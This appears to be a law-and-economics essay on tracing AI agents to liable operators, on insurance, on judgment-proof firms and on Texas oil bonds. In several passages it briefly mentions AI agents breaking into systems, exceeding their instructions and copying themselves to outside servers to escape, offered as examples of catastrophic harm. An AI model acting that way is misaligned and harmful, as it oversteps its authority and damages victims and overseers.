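# Traceable AI agent operators, liability and insurance against catastrophe

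## How liability and insurance are meant to reduce harm

Accident liability law lets someone who suffers a loss recover money, called damages, from the party that caused it. Insurers take on such losses in return for a regular payment, the premium. Economists and lawyers have long studied liability and insurance together as a way to make dangerous activities safer, since a company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent some of it. Several now ask whether the same arrangement could work for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction.

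Liability influences a party's behaviour only if victims can identify that party and it has the money to pay. An AI agent owns nothing and no court can order it to pay, so advocates of traceability want every agent linked to a person or company that can be held liable. The main objection is that an agent might do far more damage than whoever ran it could pay for. Identifying that party would then bring victims little, and the threat of a lawsuit would deter little. There is also disagreement about whether it is enough to trace an agent to the organisation that deployed it, or whether it must be traced to the individual who gave it the task.

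### Who might have to pay

An AI agent can involve a developer, a deploying organisation and a user. Travel booking is one of the uses listed by Gabison and Xian (2025) in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. The developer trains the language model on which the booking agent runs. The deploying organisation is the travel firm that builds a booking service on the model and offers it to the public, and the user is the traveller who asks for a cheap route to Lisbon. A developer that sells its own booking agent is also the deploying organisation. "Operator" means whichever of the three runs the agent and could be held responsible for it. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect developers and deploying organisations usually to be separate at first, with many intermediary firms buying the labour of agents from a handful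 of developers.

Now suppose the agent, while looking for a lower fare, breaks into an airline's reservation system and brings it down for a day. The airline may have no contract with any of the three parties. If so, it has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs whether or not the people involved had an agreement.

What the airline can recover depends on the rule the court applies. Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, explains that negligence is the ordinary rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. American law also holds commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. It holds employers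 liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, which is the standard example of vicarious liability, one party's liability for what another does on its behalf.

Whether vicarious liability applies to software is unsettled. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend the rule for employers to AI agents. Gabison and Xian see an obstacle, because a legal principal-agent relationship requires both sides to agree and current language-model agents cannot meaningfully do so.

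### Why a duty to pay changes behaviour

The basic model of accidents in Shavell's survey needs three quantities. Let x be what a party spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and H the harm in money if the accident happens. Spending more lowers the probability, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)H,

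the cost of care plus the expected harm, and the best level of care is the x that makes this sum smallest. A party that never has to pay for accidents sees only the first term, so it spends nothing. Strict liability adds the second term to its own accounts. Its private sum is then identical to society's, and self-interest leads it to the level of care that a well-informed planner would have picked.

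In a hypothetical case, an operator's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $10bn of harm, so the expected harm is $100m a year. A precaution, such as closer monitoring by staff who can halt the agents, costs $30m a year and halves the chance to 0.5%. This reduces expected harm by $50m a year, which is more than the precaution costs, so it is worth taking.

| Yearly cost, $m | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
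|---|---|---|
| Society: care plus expected harm | 100 | 80 |
| Operator, if it is never liable | 0 | 30 |
| Operator under strict liability | 100 | 80 |
| Operator under negligence | 100 | 30 |

The negligence row depends on how much care courts decide was due. The best-known test is the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia entry comparing the two rules, apply the formula to each additional precaution. Here the monitoring costs $30m and reduces expected harm by $50m, so an operator that skipped it is negligent. An operator that paid for it owes nothing even if the accident happens, and the victims bear the remaining $50m of expected loss. The operator therefore has reason to take the precaution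 under either rule.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of the activity goes on. Suppose the agents earn this operator $60m a year before these costs. Under negligence, it spends $30m on monitoring, keeps $30m and carries on, even though running the agents leaves society as a whole $20m worse off. Under strict liability, the operator would bear that $20m loss itself and would run fewer agents or none. Shavell shows that the excess activity under negligence matters more when the expected harm remaining after proper care is larger, so it is a real consideration for any technology whose worst accidents are very large.

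Courts also need less information under strict liability, because they have to measure only the harm. A negligence ruling requires them to work out the right level of care and then establish what the defendant did. Care that a court cannot observe, such as how attentively staff read an agent's logs, tends to drop out of the negligence standard. Under strict liability, operators still have a financial reason to take such care, because it makes them less likely to have to pay damages.

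All of this assumes an operator that knows its risks, always faces suit when it does harm and can pay whatever the court awards.

### What a premium does

Two kinds of insurance could cover the airline's loss. Liability insurance pays what the insured party owes to others, so the travel firm might buy it. First-party insurance covers the buyer's own losses, so the airline might buy it against outages. The airline's policy could pay even if nobody ever learned whose agent was responsible, but only the travel firm's policy can change how carefully that firm runs its agents.

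Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, a fair premium equals the expected payout. In the example, that is $100m a year for an operator without the monitoring and $50m for one with it. Insurance turns a loss that would come on average once a century into a yearly bill, which the operator can reduce by taking the precaution. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that this is particularly useful for AI developers, because the most successful of them are likely to be those that most underestimate the dangers, a form of the winner's curse. A premium gives them a definite cost now in place of a very uncertain one later.

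The discount works only if the insurer can see the precaution. Otherwise the insurer must charge careful and careless operators the same, and a fully insured operator saves nothing by spending $30m on monitoring. This weaker incentive to take care is called moral hazard. The textbook remedy is partial cover, which leaves some of the loss with the insured. For a rare disaster, that share has to be very large. The monitoring lowers the yearly chance of an accident by half a percentage point, so it repays its $30m only if the operator would bear at least $6bn of the $10bn loss.

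Insurers therefore do more than hold back part of the cover. They inspect their customers, make cover conditional on safety practices and refuse claims from those who broke the terms. Some also pay for safety research. Whether such efforts outweigh the moral hazard is a long-running argument, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that insurers have managed it in some industries and failed in others. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

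People have long distrusted liability insurance for this reason. The Soviet Union banned it, and some American jurisdictions still forbid insurance against punitive damages, which courts add as punishment. Shavell thinks this general distrust is misplaced. In the basic model, where injurers can pay in full, restricting liability insurance does not improve matters even when insurers cannot observe how much care injurers take. This result does not hold for injurers who cannot pay in full, and Shavell allows that a ban might sometimes give them a stronger incentive to take care.

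### What counts as a catastrophe

Trout's 2025 article uses "catastrophe" for harms that are infrequent and sudden and cost more than $100m. A reactor meltdown and a major oil rig spill both qualify, as would an AI model copying itself to outside servers during testing and committing several serious cybercrimes before anyone shut it down. The $10bn accident in the example is 100 times this threshold.

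Trout's earlier paper proposes special liability rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The criteria might include a monetary threshold, but also the type of technical failure, the involvement of chemical, biological or nuclear threats, or damage to critical infrastructure. Including near misses matters because completed disasters alone would provide very few cases to learn from.

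The upper boundary is less exact. Weil and colleagues expect damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for instance from the failure of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, to strain insurers' capacity. Trout suggests that a liability cap much above about $200bn would not make developers any more careful and would only make them do less. A disaster that causes less damage than this is at least conceivably insurable, because courts would still be operating, most victims or their heirs could still sue, and a large enough pool of capital could pay.

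Losses beyond that range are too large for any insurer to cover, and the most extreme harms, such as the collapse of a society or human extinction, would leave no working court to award damages. The prospect of a later lawsuit cannot deter those extreme harms, so any financial deterrent has to take effect earlier. Weil and colleagues would expand punitive damages for this purpose, which could let a court make an operator pay them for a lesser accident that might easily have been far worse. The $10bn example and most of the argument over tracing concern insurable disasters.

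Liability insurance is also limited to accidents. As Trout notes, nobody can buy cover for an attack they intend to commit. If a user uses an agent to attack a hospital's computers, that is first a matter for the police, but the hospital may still want to know whether the developer or the deploying organisation was careless in letting it happen.

### When liability works worse than regulation

Instead of making parties pay for harm afterwards, regulators can tell them beforehand what they must do. According to *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), the choice between liability and regulation depends on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

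Liability usually has an advantage over regulation in its use of information, because it leaves decisions about care to the party that runs the activity, which tends to know its own circumstances best. A regulator that cannot tell operators apart has to set a single standard, which makes the safer ones spend too much on precautions and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little. The advantage shrinks or reverses where the authorities know something that the parties do not, or where the parties underestimate the danger. Either approach could have the advantage for AI agents. A travel firm knows which systems its agents can reach, but the developer or a public testing body may know far more about how the underlying model misbehaves.

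Liability also tends to cost less to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Several estimates that Shavell cites in the 2005 survey put the administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. When harm is spread thinly over millions of people, litigating it can cost more than preventing it by regulation.

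The other two considerations weaken liability directly, and a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes them into the accident model. Let q be the probability that a party which does harm faces suit for it, and let y be the value of everything it owns. With the harm written as H, the party now chooses its care to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min{H, y}.

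The last factor is the smaller of the harm, H, and the party's assets, y, because a court cannot collect more than the defendant has. If q is 1 and y is at least H, the expression equals the original one and the party takes the right amount of care; otherwise it takes too little.

Traceability is meant to raise q, the chance that a party that causes harm is sued. One reason the paper gives for a party escaping suit is that the harm "might be difficult to trace to its source". If the operator in the example has ample assets but its victims can identify it only some of the time, the monitoring saves it q times $50m a year. The monitoring still costs $30m, so the operator gains from paying for it only if q is above 60%. One proposal for raising q is to have the agent carry an identifier that a registry could link to a legal person.

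A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award, so it has less to lose than the harm would cost. Tracing does not change how much an operator owns. An operator's expected payment after an accident is the chance that it is traced and held liable, multiplied by the smaller of the harm and its assets. Even perfect tracing therefore cannot raise that payment above the value of the operator's assets.

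In the companion paper, Shavell concludes that liability and regulation generally work best together. The threat of damages leads the more dangerous parties to take more care than the safety standard requires, so the regulator can set that standard somewhat lower than it otherwise would. But if the probability of suit (q) or the parties' assets (y) are low enough, no party does more than the standard requires, and adding liability to regulation gains nothing. In the 1984 article, Shavell finds existing practice broadly sensible by these tests, because the law leaves the typical tort mainly to liability and directly regulates many serious hazards to health and the environment.

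## The case for tracing every agent to a party that can be sued

A victim who wants damages has to name a defendant before a court will consider whether strict liability or negligence applies. In the magazine article *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) asked readers to imagine an AI agent that sells them faulty goods or steals their deposit: "who are you going to sue?" Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) wrote that the victims of untraceable agents "have no recourse". The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 turned out to be OpenAI's, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that later attacks could be harder to attribute. An attacker could cover its tracks, or an agent with no human behind it could run on servers that nobody watches closely.

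Courts can find human defendants only because states created ways to identify people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write that China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BC to tax and conscript people. Ancient Athens let only registered citizens own land or enforce contracts in court, and companies today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued there. AI agents had no equivalent at the time of the paper. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that most work on governing AI concerns what the rules should be, and that registers and similar legal infrastructure also need attention.

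Technical standards have since filled part of the gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) finds that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

### From a harm to a more careful operator

Liability makes operators more careful only if seven conditions hold. The booking agent that brings down an airline's reservation system illustrates them.

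| Link | What has to happen | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The airline notices the break-in and measures its loss | It has nothing to claim for |
| Agent | The airline works out which agent broke in | It knows only that some software did |
| Legal person | Someone links that agent to the travel firm | The airline has nobody to sue |
| Judgment | A court holds the travel firm liable | The airline knows the firm, but the firm owes nothing |
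| Assets | The firm or its insurer can pay | The airline wins and collects little |
| Premium | The insurer charges more for riskier agents | Careful and careless firms pay the same |
| Care | The firm pays for monitoring to cut its costs | The next accident is as likely as the last |

The insurer sets its premium and the firm decides how closely to monitor its agents before anything has gone wrong, so both have to guess how a lawsuit would turn out. If they expect that the airline will never learn whose agent caused the harm, the insurer will charge a low premium and the firm will see monitoring as a waste of money.

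An agent ID, an identifier that a registry or provider can connect to a legal person, would help with the second and third links, but it would not help the firm pay damages. The argument is therefore that tracing is necessary for liability to work. That is hard to dispute, because a victim who cannot find the operator cannot recover damages from it, even if the liability rule is strict and the operator is rich.

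Tracing could also help operators win business. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, expect people to deal more readily with an agent if they know that someone is accountable for it, much as passengers accept rides from strangers whose identity a ride-hailing company has checked. If so, honest operators would want IDs even if nobody made them register.

### How reliable tracing has to be

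If every suit succeeds, the hypothetical operator with ample assets recoups the $30m a year it spends on monitoring only when q, the probability that it faces suit after an accident, is at least 0.6. That is harder to reach than it sounds, because several steps must all succeed. Suppose the victim must identify the agent from its own records, find a genuine registration behind it, and then get the registry to disclose the operator's name. If each step independently works 85% of the time, all three work 61% of the time, which is just enough. At 80% each, the figure falls to 51% and the operator skips the monitoring.

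The threshold for each precaution is its yearly cost divided by the yearly reduction in expected harm. A $10m measure that achieved the same $50m reduction as the monitoring would be worth buying at a q of only 0.2, while a $45m measure would need a q of 0.9. Partial tracing therefore has some value, and each improvement in tracing makes a few more precautions worth buying.

Tracing also affects whether the operator runs its agents at all. The agents earn the operator $60m a year before monitoring and damages, but society would be better off without them even if the operator paid for monitoring. At a q of 0.4, the operator runs them without monitoring and expects to keep $20m a year after paying $40m in damages, while society as a whole loses $40m. Once q rises above 0.6, the operator would lose money with or without monitoring, so it stops running them.

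In principle, courts could make up for poor tracing with larger awards. If victims can find the operator only half the time, doubling the damages from $10bn to $20bn restores its expected payment to $10bn. But the operator would then need to be able to pay $20bn, whereas perfect tracing would give it the same incentive with only $10bn.

### The first proposals for agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Identifying only the model would be too coarse, because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them, and that could change who is liable. The ID, which the paper compares to an aircraft's tail number, is a unique string of characters with other information attached, such as past incidents and links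 to any agents the instance has created.

Their most developed example is a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to defraud people by phone, and the agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different deploying organisations. Each sub-agent has to show the phone company an ID that links back to the original agent, and the company stores that ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police use the call records to identify the deploying organisations, get a warrant for their logs if necessary, and follow the links to the original agent and its user.

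Chan and colleagues concede that the police might do the same by tracing internet addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time. They recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

The 2025 paper, which shares several authors with the earlier one, concentrates on linking an agent to a legal person. It calls this "identity binding", which means confirming who a person or company is, then attaching that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when necessary, as internet providers already do in criminal investigations. More than one party may be responsible. An agent might be traced to the employee who used it, the managers who reviewed its work and the company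 that employs them all, or to an insurer that has agreed to take on some of the responsibility.

Existing logins already make some agents traceable. A bank, for example, knows whose account an agent is using. But many online accounts lead only to a pseudonym, and an agent's credentials for one service cannot link it to its actions on another or to the sub-agents it created.

Hadfield and Koh consider a stronger rule, under which any agent that enters into a contract or transaction must have a registered person or organisation that is legally accountable "for any and all of the agent's actions". This would strengthen the judgment link as well as the tracing links, because the registered party could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

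Hadfield and Koh also see why courts and legislatures might resist such a rule. The law rarely makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor avoid, and someone who acts through a human agent is normally liable only for acts within that agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" sets almost no limits. They conclude that AI agents will probably need new liability rules.

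Blycha and colleagues are less worried about unforeseeable behaviour, because courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. After the published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a deploying organisation can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen its own agent doing so. This seems a good answer for familiar kinds of misbehaviour, including the break-in at the airline, but it does not settle how far an agent's authority extends when its instructions are vague.

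### A registry that keeps names private

Hadfield and colleagues describe the most concrete design, which came from an August 2026 workshop on infrastructure for agents with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. In the airline example, the design would work as follows.

Before its agent does any business, the travel firm registers it with a third-party registry and agrees to be its "principal", the legal person responsible for it. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), which stands for the firm without revealing its name. In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so an airline and a hotel could not combine their records to track the same customer.

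The firm also files an agent profile, which lists the models the agent runs on, the evaluations those models have been through, the company that provides the agent and the agent's principal. The profile sets out what the agent may do and who authorised it. It can include other details that a particular industry might want, such as a short description of the agent's purpose.

The airline decides how much to check when the agent tries to use its booking system. It might let any agent look up fares, ask for a valid PPID before selling a ticket, and query the profile for proof of authority before letting an agent change hundreds of reservations. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for riskier activities, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

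If the agent then does damage, the airline takes the PPID from its logs and goes through the courts. A neutral third party holds the sensitive records in escrow and would release them only through due process of law, and only as far as the case requires. The airline learns that the agent belongs to the travel firm and can sue the firm.

The scheme can start without a new law or public body, because companies could build it from existing and proposed standards. Its reliability depends heavily on how secure the identifiers are. Chan and colleagues (2024) list three ways to cheat: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one, and attaching someone else's genuine ID to one's own agent. Encryption and digital signatures make all three harder, but they still warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, since an innocent user could be blamed if their ID is stolen.

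### Singapore's debate

Singapore's parliament debated a national registry for AI agents on 4 November 2026. Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed the registry to let different parties verify an agent's identity and permissions. According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), Tin argued that agents now act on people's behalf and can no longer be treated as machines that humans operate.

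Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied for the government, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Lau said that agents can act for people but "cannot answer for us", and that confidence in them depends on knowing who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. Lau supported the proposal's aims but did not commit to a national registry, saying the government would assess whether one might eventually be needed.

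Meanwhile, one public agency is working with Google, Cloudflare and others to see whether the domain name system, which matches web addresses to computers, could also identify agents. Another is building an internal register of the agents that government bodies use and the officers responsible for them. The government announced plans in June for a registry of agents for its 150,000 public officers, according to *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers* (Fon, 2026).

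Singapore's central bank has gone furthest. On 19 November its head, Chia Der Jiun, announced a "know your agent" protocol that will give banks information about who an agent is, whom it represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). Chia also asked who is responsible if an agent goes beyond its instructions, which the protocol alone will not settle. Singapore's general position is that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to the summary in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) of the framework for agents that the government published in January.

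Lau and Chia were mainly concerned with everyday trust in payments and other services. A registry built for that purpose would also help the victims of a much larger accident, if it covered the agent that caused it.

### What an insurer would do with an identity

An insurer that covers the travel firm has to know which agents it is covering. When the airline makes a claim, the insurer will want proof that the agent belonged to the firm and was the version covered by the policy. A registered profile would provide some of that proof, for example by showing whether the firm had switched models since taking out the policy.

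Tracing each agent to a registered firm also gives insurers a claims history. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a system in which every agent must carry liability insurance, with premiums that depend on its reputation, safety certificates and past performance. This works only if the record stays with a party that cannot easily shed it, such as the registered firm. Otherwise, an operator could retire an agent with a bad record, launch an identical one the next day and pay the rate for newcomers. Insurers could combine the claims history with records of how the agents behave, which *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to convert into the loss estimates that insurance contracts need.

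After paying a claim, the insurer can try to recover the money from others who were at fault, a right called subrogation. For example, the developer may have ignored a known flaw in the model, or an auditor may have certified the agent without testing it. The insurer can identify these companies from the profile. The airline may never think of suing them, but an insurer that has just paid a large claim has a strong reason to, and the risk of being sued gives developers and auditors a reason to be careful too.

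Poor tracing undermines all this, even for an insurer that knows exactly which precautions its customers take. If q is 0.4, the fair premium for the hypothetical operator is $40m a year without monitoring and $20m with it. The $20m discount does not cover the $30m cost of monitoring. The insurer cannot afford to offer more, because most of the accidents monitoring prevents would never have led to a claim.

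Blycha and colleagues argue that if the law imposes strict liability on deploying organisations before they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk, its scale could discourage them from using agents at all.

### Operators that refuse to register

Criminals do not want to be found and will not register, so a registration system could burden honest firms and miss the people most likely to do harm.

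The usual reply is to make access to services depend on registration. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks and other important services to ask agents for IDs. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents. An unregistered agent could still exist, but it would struggle to open an account or make a large payment. Requiring registration is considerably stricter than the 2024 proposal, which kept services open to agents without IDs. It is also stricter than the workshop's design wherever that design leaves checking optional, and optional checks will not stop someone determined to use an unregistered agent.

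Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would also reward those who register. The lowest of the scheme's three tiers gives an agent little more than a unique identifier. Higher tiers bring legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive to join. Courts could still "pierce the veil" and hold the owners personally liable if they abuse the arrangement. But limited liability caps what victims can collect, so this way of improving tracing weakens the assets link.

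Some operators will get around any ID requirement. Chan and colleagues accept that IDs "cannot wholly prevent undesirable behavior" because people could lend them, or use them to obtain things for others, as adults buy alcohol for minors. An agent that breaks into a system has no reason to present its ID. In the airline example, the victim may find a PPID in its logs only because the agent had searched for fares normally just before the break-in.

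Investigators would then need another way to trace the agent, and the most promising is through the computing power that every agent needs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) bases a proposal for legal personhood on this dependence, which is just as useful for tracing. If companies that rent out AI chips had to know who their customers were, investigators could trace even an agent that never identified itself to its victims to a paying customer. The check would miss agents running on stolen computers or on computers that people own themselves. The means of detecting and remedying harm by agents are still immature, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

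The objection therefore limits what tracing can achieve, but the argument from liability still holds because it is mainly about careless operators. Damages were never likely to deter someone planning an attack, and liability insurance would not cover the attack. A travel firm that wants to sell tickets has little to gain from hiding its identity and would lose business if it did.

### Agents that copy, split and merge

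People keep one identity for life, but an agent can copy itself a thousand times in a minute, split into versions that develop differently, or merge with another agent. It is not obvious what a single fixed ID would refer to afterwards.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which tells one agent from another. A lawsuit for damages needs mainly the thin kind. If one of a thousand copies brings down the airline's system, the airline has to show that the travel firm was running it, but which copy it was makes little difference. Thick identification matters more to someone who wants to restrict or penalise the agents themselves.

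Registries can keep agents traceable to a responsible party by recording which agents they came from. Hadfield and colleagues want a protocol that tracks an agent's ancestry and permissions, and that works equally well whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Chan and colleagues had worked out some of the rules in 2024. A branch of an earlier session gets its own ID with a link to its ancestor, and a system assembled from several agents gets a new ID with links to each of them. If agents from two firms merged, these links would lead to both firms, and a court would have to divide the responsibility, as courts already do when several companies contribute to one accident.

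The record can still be wrong, because a user could copy the contents of one session into a new one by hand, or combine two rented agents through their own software, without the deploying organisations noticing. Each organisation would still know which customer account it was serving, and that may be enough for a lawsuit. An agent that escapes to outside servers is a harder case, because nobody there has registered it. Tracing it would depend on evidence of where it came from, and the law would have to hold its original operator liable for what it did after escaping.

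Hadfield and Koh note that copies of the same agent in many firms may all make the same mistake at once, so their errors do not average out. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1tn off share prices in 15 minutes. A registry could assign each copy's share of the damage to the right firm, but it could not prevent all those firms and their insurers from having to pay at the same time.

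## The case that tracing fails when damages exceed the operator's assets

An airline could use a registry to identify whose agent brought down its reservation system, but it might still recover only a small part of its loss if the operator has too few assets. *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers 1983) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyze how this limit on recovery affects the behavior of the party at fault. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100m in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because the utility can lose no more than its $100m.

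Economists came to use "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the two because a defendant nobody can find and a defendant who cannot pay respond differently to the threat of a lawsuit. Agent IDs and registries help find the defendant. The objection to relying on them is that the problem in a catastrophe is mostly that the defendant cannot pay.

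### What an operator with $2bn would do

In the earlier example, monitoring that costs $30m a year cuts the yearly chance of a $10bn accident from 1% to 0.5%. It therefore saves the operator 0.5% of whatever it would lose in an accident. With q again as the chance of facing suit and y as the operator's assets, the monitoring pays for itself under strict liability only if

q × min{$10bn, y} ≥ $6bn.

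A perfectly traced operator will therefore pay for the monitoring only if it has assets of at least $6bn. If it has only $2bn, the monitoring saves it $10m a year and costs $30m, so it skips it. Better tracing cannot change that decision, because q is already 1.

The operator also has too little reason to stop running its agents. The agents earn $60m a year and the operator expects to lose $20m a year in damages (1% of $2bn), so its expected gain is $40m a year. The expected loss to society as a whole is $40m a year, because the expected harm is $100m.

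The operator has even less reason to limit the size of an accident than to make one less likely. Suppose it could restrict how many outside systems each agent can reach, so that the same accident would do $4bn of harm instead of $10bn. Expected harm would fall by $60m a year, but the operator would save nothing, because it would lose its $2bn in either case. It would gain from reducing the harm only if it could bring it below $2bn.

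Limited assets also weaken the demand for insurance. With the monitoring in place, a fair premium for $10bn of cover is $50m a year, but without insurance or monitoring the operator expects to lose only $20m a year. Four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that the operator could otherwise leave to its victims. In Shavell's model, a party that is indifferent to risk buys no liability cover if it owns less than the harm it might cause, and a party that dislikes risk buys none if its assets are below a critical level. Insurers cannot offer a monitoring discount to operators that don't buy cover, which is one reason some people want to make cover compulsory.

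### Negligence and larger awards

A negligence rule gives poorer operators a stronger incentive to pay for monitoring, provided the court can verify whether they did. Because a careful operator owes nothing, monitoring removes the whole 1% yearly chance of having to pay damages. That saves twice as much as under strict liability, so the threshold falls from $6bn to $3bn.

| Operator's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability, $m | Yearly saving under negligence, $m | Does it pay $30m for monitoring? |
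|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 0.25 | 0.5 | No |
| $2bn | 10 | 20 | No |
| $4bn | 20 | 40 | Only under negligence |
| $6bn | 30 | 60 | Yes, though it only breaks even under strict liability |
| $10bn or more | 50 | 100 | Yes |

All the figures in the table assume perfect tracing. The operator with $4bn in assets does less damage under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, running its agents still leaves society $20m a year worse off, but under strict liability it would run them without monitoring and the loss would be $40m a year.

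This advantage can disappear when a court looks closely at causation, one of the conditions Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan raise against the usual preference for negligence. Half of the accidents in the example would happen even with monitoring. If a careless operator can show that its accident was one of those, the court may find that its carelessness did not cause the harm. The operator then expects to pay for only half of its accidents, so the saving from monitoring drops back to 0.5% of its assets and the threshold returns to $6bn.

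Limited assets also make larger awards a weaker remedy for poor tracing. If q is 0.5, doubling the award to $20bn makes the monitoring worth buying under strict liability only if the operator has at least $12bn, and so an expected loss of at least $6bn. An operator with $10bn would expect to lose only $5bn and would skip the monitoring.

With perfect tracing, $6bn would have been enough. Courts have little room to charge operators with limited assets more, so the argument about assets is in one way a reason to improve tracing.

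Tracing also still matters for cheaper precautions. An operator with $2bn in assets would just break even on a measure that cost $10m a year and halved the chance of the disaster, provided victims could always trace the operator. It would refuse the measure if they could do so only half the time.

Some precautions also prevent smaller accidents, whose damages the operator can afford. Suppose its agents also have a 20% chance each year of causing a separate $200m accident, and the monitoring halves that chance too. This saves the operator an average of $20m a year in damages, which, with the $10m saved on the larger disaster, covers the monitoring's $30m cost. Tracing could then make even the operator with $2bn more careful about a $10bn disaster. The objection is strongest for precautions that help only against the disaster, such as preparing for an agent that copies itself to outside servers.

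### Can limited assets make an operator more careful?

Spending on safety reduces what victims can later collect. If the operator with $2bn spends $30m on monitoring and the disaster happens anyway, its victims can take at most $1.97bn, so they have in effect paid for the monitoring. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that this subsidy can offset the usual effect of limited assets and may even lead a party to spend too much on care. Shavell had noticed that care reduces the wealth available for damages but left this out of the 1986 model as unimportant.

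The subsidy equals spending on care multiplied by the chance that the accident happens anyway. If that chance were 40%, victims would bear 40 cents of every dollar spent on care, which could change the operator's decision. In the example the chance is 0.5%, so the subsidy on $30m of monitoring is $150,000. With the subsidy, a perfectly traced operator starts paying for monitoring once it has $5.97bn in assets, rather than $6bn.

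The subsidy also complicates the comparison between liability rules. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. This is because a careful party receives the subsidy only if it still has to pay after an accident, and negligence law excuses it from paying. For a disaster as rare as the one in the example, the effect is too small to reverse Shavell's ranking, and negligence keeps its lower threshold as long as the court does not excuse accidents that monitoring would not have prevented.

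### What happened when Texas made oil producers post bonds

Under the model, small firms will take less care and run too many risky projects, even when everyone knows who they are. Oil and gas production in Texas is a good test, because the state licenses every operator and records who runs each lease. An operator can still go bankrupt and leave its wells unplugged. The state is then left with "orphan" wells, which can pollute land and water.

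In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to post a bond, under which an outside company promises to pay if the operator does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depended on the operator's finances and safety record. A driller that had been relying on bankruptcy to escape the cost of accidents now had to pay someone else to take on that risk.

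Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the new bond requirement to measure the effect of bankruptcy protection. The requirement took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so Boomhower could compare firms that already had to hold a bond with similar firms that did not yet have to.

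Many of the smallest firms left the industry. Boomhower reports in the paper's online appendix that the requirement raised the share of all firms leaving in a year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. Among firms already producing before 1997, 28% of the smallest fifth left in the year the requirement took effect, up from 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. About 16% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms moved to other operators that year, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. Production by the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5% as they became bonded.

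The environmental record improved as well:

| Outcome | Change after the reform |
|---|---|
| Wells orphaned by departing firms | From about 16 a month to about 3 |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down by about 23% |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down by about 69% |

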